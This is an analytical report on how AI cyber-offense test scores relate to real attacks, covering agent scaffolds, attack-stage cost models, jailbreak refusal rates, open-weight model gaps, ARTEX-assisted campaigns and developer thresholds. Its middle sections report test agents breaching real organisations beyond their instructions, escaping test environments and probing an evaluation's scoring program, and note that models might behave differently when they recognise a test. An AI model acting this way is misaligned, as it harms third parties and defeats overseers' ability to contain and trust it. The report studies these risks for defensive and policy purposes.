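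The scaffold mattered much more on the live network than on short puzzles. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges in the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. The Cybench scores alone would have given an evaluator no reason to expect this gap.

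ARTEMIS reported more false findings than the professionals, and it struggled with anything that needed a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a machine with a web-based remote console, but ARTEMIS reported minor problems there and moved on. It did better on an old server that modern browsers could not open. The professionals gave up on it, while ARTEMIS worked from the command line and found a flaw.

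Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising where a weakness might be than exploiting it. A person who could tell it where to look would therefore have got more out of it than its score suggests.

The test was easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. The sample was also too small for reliable statistical comparisons, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

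Human help has remained valuable even though the rankings have changed. AISI has since used AI models to look for faulty settings in its own cloud systems. It got more conclusive results from the methods that took more human effort, such as having a person work alongside the agent.

### Which stages of an attack are expensive?

RAND recommends that researchers measure uplift on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Google DeepMind had already proposed a way to find these tasks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) ask which stages of an attack require the most resources, then test whether a model can reduce the resources needed.

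Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, ransomware and other malware, and attacks that exploit unknown flaws. To estimate costs, they asked ten security experts at Google to study 13 major past attacks, such as NotPetya and the Equifax breach. The experts estimated how many days a Google security specialist of average skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into money and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

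| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | builds the malicious tools | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | studies the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | uses a flaw to break in | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | gets the tools to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
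| Command and control | communicates with captured machines | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | secures a lasting foothold | 3.2% | 2 |

The saving from a model depends on the stage's share of the total cost and on how much of that stage the model can do:

new cost = old cost × (1 − share of the stage × part of the stage's cost removed)

An attack might cost $100,000, split among its stages in the average proportions. A model that scores 100% on a test of installation, and does all of that work for free, lowers the cost to $96,800. A mediocre model that removes only half the cost of weaponisation lowers it to about $82,000. The second model saves the attacker more than five times as much, although it would rank far below the first in a table of test scores.

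Scores on cheap stages can become more important once the expensive stages get cheaper. If a model eliminated the cost of weaponisation, the attack would cost about $64,000, and reconnaissance would rise from 19% of the total to about 30%. Testers would then have to look for bottlenecks again.

The estimates fit skilled attackers better than novices. Installation is cheap for a specialist at Google, but someone who doesn't know how to do it can't complete the attack. A model that handles only installation could make the attack possible for that person, provided they can manage the other stages. The 13 attacks were also among the most damaging of their time, and costs would probably be split differently in an attack on a small manufacturer.

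Rodriguez and colleagues tried their method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and related skills, but only about 6% of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. The model is too old for its scores to mean much today, but the method still works with newer models.

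### Is a human expert cheaper?

Shortly after Mythos Preview first finished "The Last Ones", Bowley argued in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply and reliably. He started from the cost data for earlier models in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, where a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and Bowley assumed it would use more tokens on the harder steps, so he estimated $880 per run. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which brings the cost to at least $2,900 per success. He estimated that an expert would need 14 hours and charge $1,750 to $2,625.

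His estimate of the model's cost was probably too high even then. AISI stopped every attempt at 100 million tokens, which cost $80 with Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview could not have used more tokens than that. At five times AISI's later figure of $85, a run would have cost about $425. His estimate of the expert's cost was probably too low, because AISI now estimates that the work takes a human about 20 hours, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800 at the same rates.

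The success rate has also doubled since, because a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per run | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowley's calculation | $880 | 3 of 10 | $2,933 |
| Bowley's run cost, newer checkpoint | $880 | 6 of 10 | $1,467 |
| Cost at the token limit, first checkpoint | $425 | 3 of 10 | $1,417 |
| Cost at the token limit, newer checkpoint | $425 | 6 of 10 | $708 |
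| Human expert, 14 hours | $1,750–2,625 | assumed certain | $1,750–2,625 |
| Human expert, 20 hours | $2,500–3,800 | assumed certain | $2,500–3,800 |

Only the first row supports Bowley's conclusion on cost, and only if the expert needs 14 hours. The price has since fallen further. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the much harder Zero Energy range cost $168, which would pay for 53 to 81 minutes of an expert's time at Bowley's rates.

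Bowley's argument about reliability is stronger, although he assumed that the expert would succeed every time. AISI's 20-hour figure is an estimate of how long an expert would need, not a measured success rate. A failed attempt on a range uses up only tokens, but a failed attempt on a real network can make the next one harder. An attacker who needs to get into one particular company may still prefer a careful expert to a model that fails four times in ten.

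The calculation looks different for an attacker who doesn't care which company they get into. With $10,000, they could pay for about 14 successful attacks by the model at $708 each, or three or four by a human expert who spends 20 hours on each. This assumes they already have a foothold in many networks as weak as "The Last Ones". They could also run the model's attempts at the same time, whereas a human expert's time is limited.

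The hourly rates are for lawful professionals. A criminal may have to pay more to hire someone, or may find no one willing. The criminal would also have trouble buying the model at the listed price, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and AISI tested a version without safeguards.

### What safeguards change

Safeguards can limit how much a model helps an attacker by making its help unreliable. In the ARTEMIS study, Claude Code refused the task, but the same Claude model worked on it without refusing in another scaffold. Whether a model refuses can therefore depend on the product built around it as well as on the model itself.

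OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through therefore fell by about four fifths. These rates are per request, so they don't show how often someone could get help with a whole attack.

The difference matters because an attack takes many requests. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who needed one answer and tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting it. Someone who needed help with five separate steps, and had one try at each, would have about a 4 in a million chance of getting all five. Real requests are not independent, since a method that works once may work again, and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account. OpenAI says it refuses a wider range of requests from accounts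 it considers higher risk and monitors more of their activity.

Safeguards of this kind should hold back a novice more than an expert, because a novice needs the model to carry out the whole attack and may have no innocent way to describe it. An expert can do much of the work alone and ask for help only with narrow technical problems, which defenders also ask about every day.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

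Attackers can avoid the developer's controls by running an open-weight model on their own or rented computers. In July 2026, AISI found that the best of these models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the most capable closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

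GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about four months behind on narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on the ranges. These two gaps account for the low and high ends of the estimate. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones".

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, followed in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The best closed models finished it six or seven times. Moonshot has since released the model's weights, according to TechInformed.

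| Model | Average steps on "The Last Ones" | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | fewer than Sonnet 4.5 | $1.19 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | $46 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 16 | $85 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 (closed) | 28.5 | not reported |

Kimi K3's average is close to that of Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, so the result fits the gap that AISI measured. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true completion rate of about 2% to 40%. It was further behind on ExploitBench, where models build attacks on known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so in 20 on average.

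Open-weight models' lower prices make up for some of the difference. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI based the open-weight costs on the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker who ran the model privately might pay more. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run it, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each.

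OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, one would match it between January and April 2027. These dates are an illustration rather than a forecast, because AISI doesn't know whether the gap will persist.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that open-weight models lag more in the reliability needed for long operations than in basic security knowledge. If so, the gap holds back novices more than skilled attackers, who could already get much of the benefit from a model like Kimi K3.

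## Have real attacks followed the rising scores?

Four changes in real attacks would support the view that rising test scores predict harm. Attacks could become more frequent, because a cheap model lets one person attack many organisations at once. They could also become faster. People with little skill could succeed at attacks that used to need a specialist. Finally, models could run whole operations while people do little more than choose a target, which is the change closest to what a cyber range measures.

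Each of these changes could have another cause. Attacks also become more frequent when someone publishes a flaw in a widely used product, and criminals automated parts of their work long before they had language models. Timing helps separate the causes. No model finished AISI's range "The Last Ones" before April 2026, so earlier attacks can't have resulted from the abilities that appeared then.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

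In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic said the attackers had used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves".

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes invented login details that did not work or presented public information as stolen secrets, which slowed the attackers down because they had to check its claims.

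Security researchers quoted in Ars Technica at the time doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Some compared the advance to hacking toolkits that have existed for decades. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that would let outsiders check its account. The estimate of 80–90% is hard to interpret. If a model runs 500 commands and a person makes five decisions, the model has done 99% of the steps, but the attack might have failed if any one of those decisions had been missing.

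Claude did this work months before any model had finished "The Last Ones", so a model with a completion rate of zero may still help skilled attackers who can step in when it fails. But the attackers succeeded against only a few of the thirty targets, which suggests that the model's help was far from decisive.

### Attacks by criminals and spies in 2026

Check Point Research (2026) reported that early in 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI tools to misuse login details on 600 FortiGate security devices in 55 countries. This attack also came before any model had finished the range, and it was more notable for its scale than its difficulty.

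Most of the best-documented cases since then involve ARTEX, a program that coordinates several AI agents to test a network's security. An anonymous developer published it in July 2026. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to models from other companies, so evaluators would call it a scaffold. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used the AI hacking tool ARTEX around the world since at least August. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives the outcomes of four cases.

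| Attackers | Targets | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, according to Microsoft | more than 2,250 customer accounts reached through the software company ConnectWise | at least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, according to CrowdStrike | more than 200 organisations in 14 countries | at least 9 compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker who also used Claude Code | three South Korean banks | personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
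| Seven suspects arrested in South Korea | more than 90 organisations | about 8.2 million records stolen |

News reports disagree about the first case. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) says the attack gave access to more than 2,250 customers, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins to that many. The second account fits better with the security company Huntress's count of 162 compromised customers.

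If these minimum figures are close to the true ones, the attackers succeeded against about 7% of the ConnectWise customers and 4 or 5% of Vapor Panda's targets. The newest models finish a far larger share of their attempts on AISI's ranges, but they don't have to gain initial access there. A low success rate may not matter much to an attacker with many targets. AISI estimates that a full-length run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19. At that price per target, an attacker who succeeded against 4.5% of targets would pay about $26 in model fees per success.

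ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda attacked its targets within 11 days, which works out to about 18 organisations a day. This is good evidence that AI agents help a group work on many targets at once, but not that the group could have broken into any particular one.

Most of the models used in these attacks were not the ones with the highest scores. The FBI analysed ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found mainly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Attackers seem to have chosen them because they were cheap and capable enough, and did not refuse requests that looked like security testing. The rise in ARTEX attacks therefore followed the release of a convenient scaffold more closely than it followed any record score. Singer and colleagues' Incalmo scaffold had made a similar difference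 in simulated networks.

### Confirmed AI use and attribution

Reports of these cases often combine claims about whether the attacker used AI, how much the AI contributed, and who the attacker was. Each claim needs different evidence. AI use is the easiest to confirm, because a developer can see what a customer asked its model to do, and investigators can examine an attacker's own server. For example, *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Check Point Research got into the databases of ten badly configured ARTEX installations in November and found that several groups were using ARTEX for profit.

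CrowdStrike, a US security company, observed the attacker's prompts in the attack on the South Korean banks, so there is strong evidence that the attacker used AI. The attacker's identity is less certain. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike linked the attack to no known group and had only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money. CrowdStrike based this assessment on the Chinese-language prompts and ARTEX's Chinese origin. The prompts are the better evidence, because anyone could download ARTEX, and South Korean police arrested seven suspects who had mostly used the same tool.

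The AI's contribution is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without it. The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. Help Net Security described a criminal case that supports this, in which a low-skilled attacker used Claude and Codex to breach 14 companies. But there are still few cases, and only attackers who succeed or get caught become known.

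### Test agents that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents also attacked real systems without being told to. Most of these agents were taking security tests at the time. The cases provide little evidence about criminals, but they are direct evidence of what recent models can do to live targets.

The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into it between 11 and 13 July during a cyber evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

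On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, starting in April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. One agent hacked an Australian government website in June. Meta and Google have each disclosed one escape from a test environment, and Irregular was running the evaluation in several of the incidents. Totals depend on what people count. TechRadar lists two events at Anthropic, although the July disclosure alone covered three organisations. A notification doesn't always mean a break-in, because unauthorised activity can be as minor as an unwanted connection.

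In AISI's own tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8% (95% Wilson interval roughly 5% to 14%). An agent can exceed its instructions without compromising anything, so this isn't the rate at which agents break into other people's systems.

Some of the usual doubts about cyber ranges don't apply to these incidents. Nobody had planted a route through Hugging Face's systems or told the agents that an attack on them was possible, and the company was running a real service with customers. The successes therefore show that at least some models can compromise organisations outside a simulation. However, hundreds of agents worked on the same target at Hugging Face, a much larger effort than a single attempt on a range. A list of incidents also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't give a completion rate for live networks.

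Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable told TechRadar that calling the agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", because companies had set up the tests and failed to contain them. Whoever is to blame, a badly contained test can still reveal what a model is able to do. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the incidents a serious reminder of the risks and argued that companies can't rely on detecting such behaviour afterwards (NCSC, 2026).

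### What the official figures show

If AI had already caused a general rise in serious attacks, national statistics should show it. The NCSC publishes annual figures for the UK, covering September to August.

| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 371 | – |
| 2024 | – | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

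The 2026 figures come from ITPro. The 2025 figures and the 89 for the year before come from Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025). The NCSC published the two oldest totals, describing them as incidents its team had "handled".

Between 2025 and 2026, reports rose by 6%, while incidents that needed support fell by 21% and nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. The 61% fall looks less dramatic over a longer period, because 2025 was an unusually bad year and the 2026 figure is close to the 2024 one. These figures show no sign of a surge in severe attacks during the months when scores rose most steeply.

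But a large change in AI-assisted attacks could easily go unnoticed in these figures. If AI had played a part in 2% of the reports in 2025, or about 35, and that number quadrupled in 2026, it would add about 104 reports, which is the increase the NCSC recorded. A reader could not tell this 6% rise from one caused by a slightly greater willingness to report attacks.

The year also ended too early to capture the recent rise in attacks. Attackers began to use ARTEX around August 2026, and the NCSC says it has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). Some of these attacks breached systems or disabled services. The size of the rise is unclear. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* mentions only "several" incidents,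 and a significant rise from a very low level could still be small compared with the 1,831 reports for the whole year.

Figures from elsewhere are inconclusive. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) received 1,164 reports in the first quarter of 2026, 3% more than in the previous quarter, but that quarter ended before any model had finished "The Last Ones". CrowdStrike (2026) found that detection leads (activity that an analyst should look into) triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. Companies now run many AI agents of their own, so some of these leads may be unrelated to attacks.

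### Why the record is hard to read

Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. If someone stole the product designs from Brackwell Pumps, the company's logs might show a login with the sales clerk's password, a series of commands and a large data transfer. The same commands would appear whether a person or a model had chosen them. Hundreds of requests a minute would suggest automation, but an ordinary script can send requests that fast without AI.

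A model's developer can see more, but only when the attacker uses its service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic's data covers only misuse of Anthropic's own models. The firm adds that the data probably understates what the most capable attackers do, since they may choose open-source models to avoid monitoring. This limit also makes trends hard to interpret. In Anthropic's data, the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%, which could mean that attackers had moved to other uses of AI or to other models.

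Public reports also lag behind events. Anthropic took about two months to disclose the espionage campaign after detecting it. The FBI issued its notice about three months after the first known ARTEX attacks, and the earliest breach by Anthropic's models became public after more than three months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so reports of attacks that depended on a model that capable might only now be appearing.

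Defenders use the same models, which can hide an increase in attackers' abilities. Two UK government pilot programmes have used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that, shortly before the NCSC published its review in November, researchers used AI to help find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. If AI made attackers 50% more likely to succeed against a given weakness, but defenders removed a third of the weaknesses, the number of successful attacks would not change (1.5 × ⅔ = 1). Defenders can also increase the number of reported attacks, because an organisation that learns of an intrusion is more likely to report it. Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to signs of an attack, rose by 52% in the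 year to August, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

Attackers were already succeeding with familiar methods, without AI. Among large UK organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public application or remote-access service. An attacker who can get into Brackwell with the clerk's password gains little from a model that could defeat a hardened network. Serious harm may therefore rise more slowly than scores, even if the scores are accurate.

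Counts of attack tools are a poor measure of how many attacks occur. Check Point Research found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX control panel, and 1,608 were still publicly accessible in November. Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running ARTEX or similar tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Security staff use the same programs to test their own networks, so only some of these machines belong to attackers. The counts also miss installations inside private networks. Several of the figures come from companies that sell protection against attacks and benefit when customers are worried.

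### The sceptical and the alarmed readings

Sceptics can point out that AI has so far made known attacks cheaper and faster but has not given attackers new abilities. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen AI used in real attacks, but never to enable a new class of attack. The NCSC said in its November advice that tools like ARTEX mostly exploit simple weaknesses, such as default passwords and badly configured systems. The security company Sophos (2026) similarly found that AI had shortened attackers' work from weeks to days but had not produced new types of attack. It also reported that criminals were taking up AI gradually and that some openly doubted it would change their work.

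On this reading, high scores on difficult ranges have little to do with the attacks of 2026. Most of those attacks used cheap models against weak targets, and would probably have happened if no model had ever solved Zero Energy. This is a strong argument about the past year, but it doesn't show that the best models lack the ability. The attacks on Hugging Face and on the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached are evidence that the best models have at least some ability.

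Those who are alarmed point to that difference between what models can do and what attackers have done with them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He also said the cause would be old weaknesses that attackers can now find at far greater scale, so he agrees with the sceptics about the methods but disagrees about the consequences. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that UK critical infrastructure will face a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware by 2028. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thinks it "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents will breach the country's defences.

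The NCSC has some record of getting such forecasts right. In an assessment of the years to 2027, it said AI tools would be highly likely to give more states and criminals access to AI-enabled intrusion. The users of ARTEX already include an espionage group, a criminal gang and an attacker who may have worked alone. But forecasts of major damage to infrastructure go further than a forecast about who would have the tools, and the fall in nationally significant incidents does not yet support them.

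Of the four changes that would link scores to harm, the evidence is strongest for faster attacks and for one group being able to attack more targets. Some evidence, mostly individual cases and the FBI's judgement, suggests that less skilled people now succeed at attacks. Evidence of autonomous operations comes mainly from test agents, because in the known attacks people still chose the targets and, at least in the 2025 campaign, made the important decisions.

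The NCSC's figures for the year to August 2027 will be the first to cover twelve months in which tools like ARTEX were freely available. If reports rise sharply but nationally significant incidents stay near 80, that will support the view that AI mainly increases the number of small attacks on weak targets. A rise in successful attacks on well-defended organisations would be much stronger evidence that attackers can now use the abilities measured on the hardest ranges.

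## How do developers and governments act on these scores?

Statistics on real attacks arrive months late, so developers and governments have to act on test results. Developers must decide whether to release a model and who may use it, and governments must decide what to tell organisations that might be attacked with it.

Many developers act on these scores by using capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The developer commits in advance to adding those safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. All the leading developers have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which call for thresholds for severe risks, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

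### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High if it removes an existing obstacle to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
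- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when a person has given it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. No model had reached Critical before GPT-6 Astra.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert advice. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent.

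Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities", which was more than OpenAI had claimed. A developer may be unable to rule out an ability because the model did very well, or because the tests were too easy to show where the model would fail.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Part of the evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench. Astra might have seen the benchmark's flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this version, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, using far fewer tokens, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

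The rest of the evidence came from expert-led tests. Astra broke through all the layers of a hardened browser, including its sandbox, and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

These expert-led results are the strongest evidence for the decision because they involve real products with working defences. They also go further than Irregular's results, in which Astra broke into part of a browser only with the sandbox off and solved none of the Elite challenges. The targets and budgets may explain the difference, or the experts may have helped the model. OpenAI did not report in its announcement how much guidance the experts gave, which matters because the condition about unknown flaws requires the model to work without human intervention.

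A Critical designation doesn't prevent a release. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra that month. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

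The release therefore depended on judging the model's safeguards as well as its ability. The safeguards had to prevent misuse and stop the model from taking unauthorised actions. To test for such actions, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and placed decoy systems nearby that they might attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of these tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the results reflect the models' own behaviour. Astra's result is encouraging about one kind of misbehaviour, but a model that recognised the decoys as a test might behave differently elsewhere.

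### Thresholds in words and tests in numbers

No score could have settled whether Astra was Critical, because OpenAI wrote the threshold in words that people have to interpret.

| Wording | Published evidence on Astra | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "many" critical systems | attacks on a browser, an operating system and a database | how many products are enough |
| "hardened" targets | success on Zero Energy with some protections off | which protections may be missing |
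| "novel" strategies | new techniques devised during the Zero Energy runs | whether a new combination of known methods counts |
| "without human intervention" | tests led by experts | how much an expert may set up or suggest |

The Zero Energy results came three months too late to inform OpenAI's decision, which would have required judgement even with them. Help Net Security reports that the models devised new techniques in Zero Energy, but if a specialist could have worked out each one from published research, reviewers might disagree about whether the attack was novel or merely competent.

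A numerical threshold would leave less room for disagreement. But if OpenAI had defined Critical as 90% on ExploitBench, a model could have reached it by remembering published attacks. Experts applying a threshold written in words can take such problems into account, but at OpenAI those experts work for or advise a company that earns money from releasing the model.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind do

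Other developers have committed themselves to different responses to the same scores. Anterola and colleagues compared the published frameworks in July 2026.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had one cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's thresholds depend on ability rather than harm, so a model could be rated High at OpenAI and still fall below DeepMind's threshold. Applying DeepMind's threshold requires not only a completion rate but also an estimate of what attackers would do with the model. One way to inform that estimate is to study which stages of an attack cost attackers the most, as DeepMind's researchers have done.

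Anthropic continued to test its models' cyber abilities but had no threshold at which it had committed to adding safeguards. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible danger but put off choosing a threshold, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category.

Anterola and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models from April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", but that result triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy.

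The companies acted more alike than this suggests. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway. Its Project Glasswing gave some of the largest technology companies a head start on fixing the flaws the model might find, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. OpenAI had treated a model as High two months before any model finished "The Last Ones", so it had not been waiting for that result. The main difference is that outsiders can compare OpenAI's decisions with a published threshold, while Anthropic could restrict one model and release the next without departing from any cyber threshold.

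According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB-53 penalises developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, but it sets no minimum threshold that applies to all developers.

One proposed minimum would require a developer to add safeguards once a model's completion rate on "The Last Ones" was distinguishable from zero, using a fixed setup and a budget of 100 million tokens. The lower end of the rate's confidence interval would have to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt could not trigger the requirement.

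However, the type of interval Anterola and colleagues chose always has a lower end above zero if the model succeeds even once. For one success in ten attempts, the 95% interval starts at about 0.25%. One lucky success would therefore still be enough to cross the threshold, and more attempts would make that more likely. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would have about a 40% chance of crossing it in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 92% chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, which prevents manipulation after the fact, but someone still has to choose that number.

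### How a doubling time lost its qualifiers

Governments can also pass test results on to businesses. In April 2026, the UK's technology secretary and its security minister wrote to business leaders that, according to AISI, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

The ministers' previous sentence was about cyber capabilities, so a careful reader would know which abilities they meant, but the sentence with the figure doesn't mention cyber. The ministers had already left out the qualifiers when Computer Weekly and techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* repeated that sentence almost word for word.

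AISI published a much narrower statement the following month. In February, it had estimated that the length of narrow cyber tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. This estimate was for tasks completed with 80% reliability using at most 2.5 million tokens.

| Missing qualifier | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| The estimate measures task length in expert time | models become twice as dangerous every four months |
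| The tasks are narrow and self-contained | the ability to carry out whole attacks grows at the same pace |
| The model succeeds 80% of the time | the length of task applies at any level of reliability |
| Each attempt has a limit of 2.5 million tokens | the pace doesn't depend on how testers run the models |
| The trend describes past models | the same growth will continue |

A doubling from 16 to 32 minutes, for example, might make no difference to an attack on Brackwell Pumps that depends on a three-hour step, but it could allow the attack to succeed if the attacker had been stuck on a step that takes an expert half an hour.

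The figure also changed. Doubling every 4 months means growth of 8 times in a year, compared with 5.9 times for doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's post gives no four-month figure for cyber tasks, so the ministers may have rounded down or used a newer calculation that included Mythos Preview, which exceeded the earlier trend.

The trend is steeper with a larger token budget, so leaving out the token limit may have made the danger look smaller. But readers also weren't told that the figure came from tasks much simpler than a real attack.

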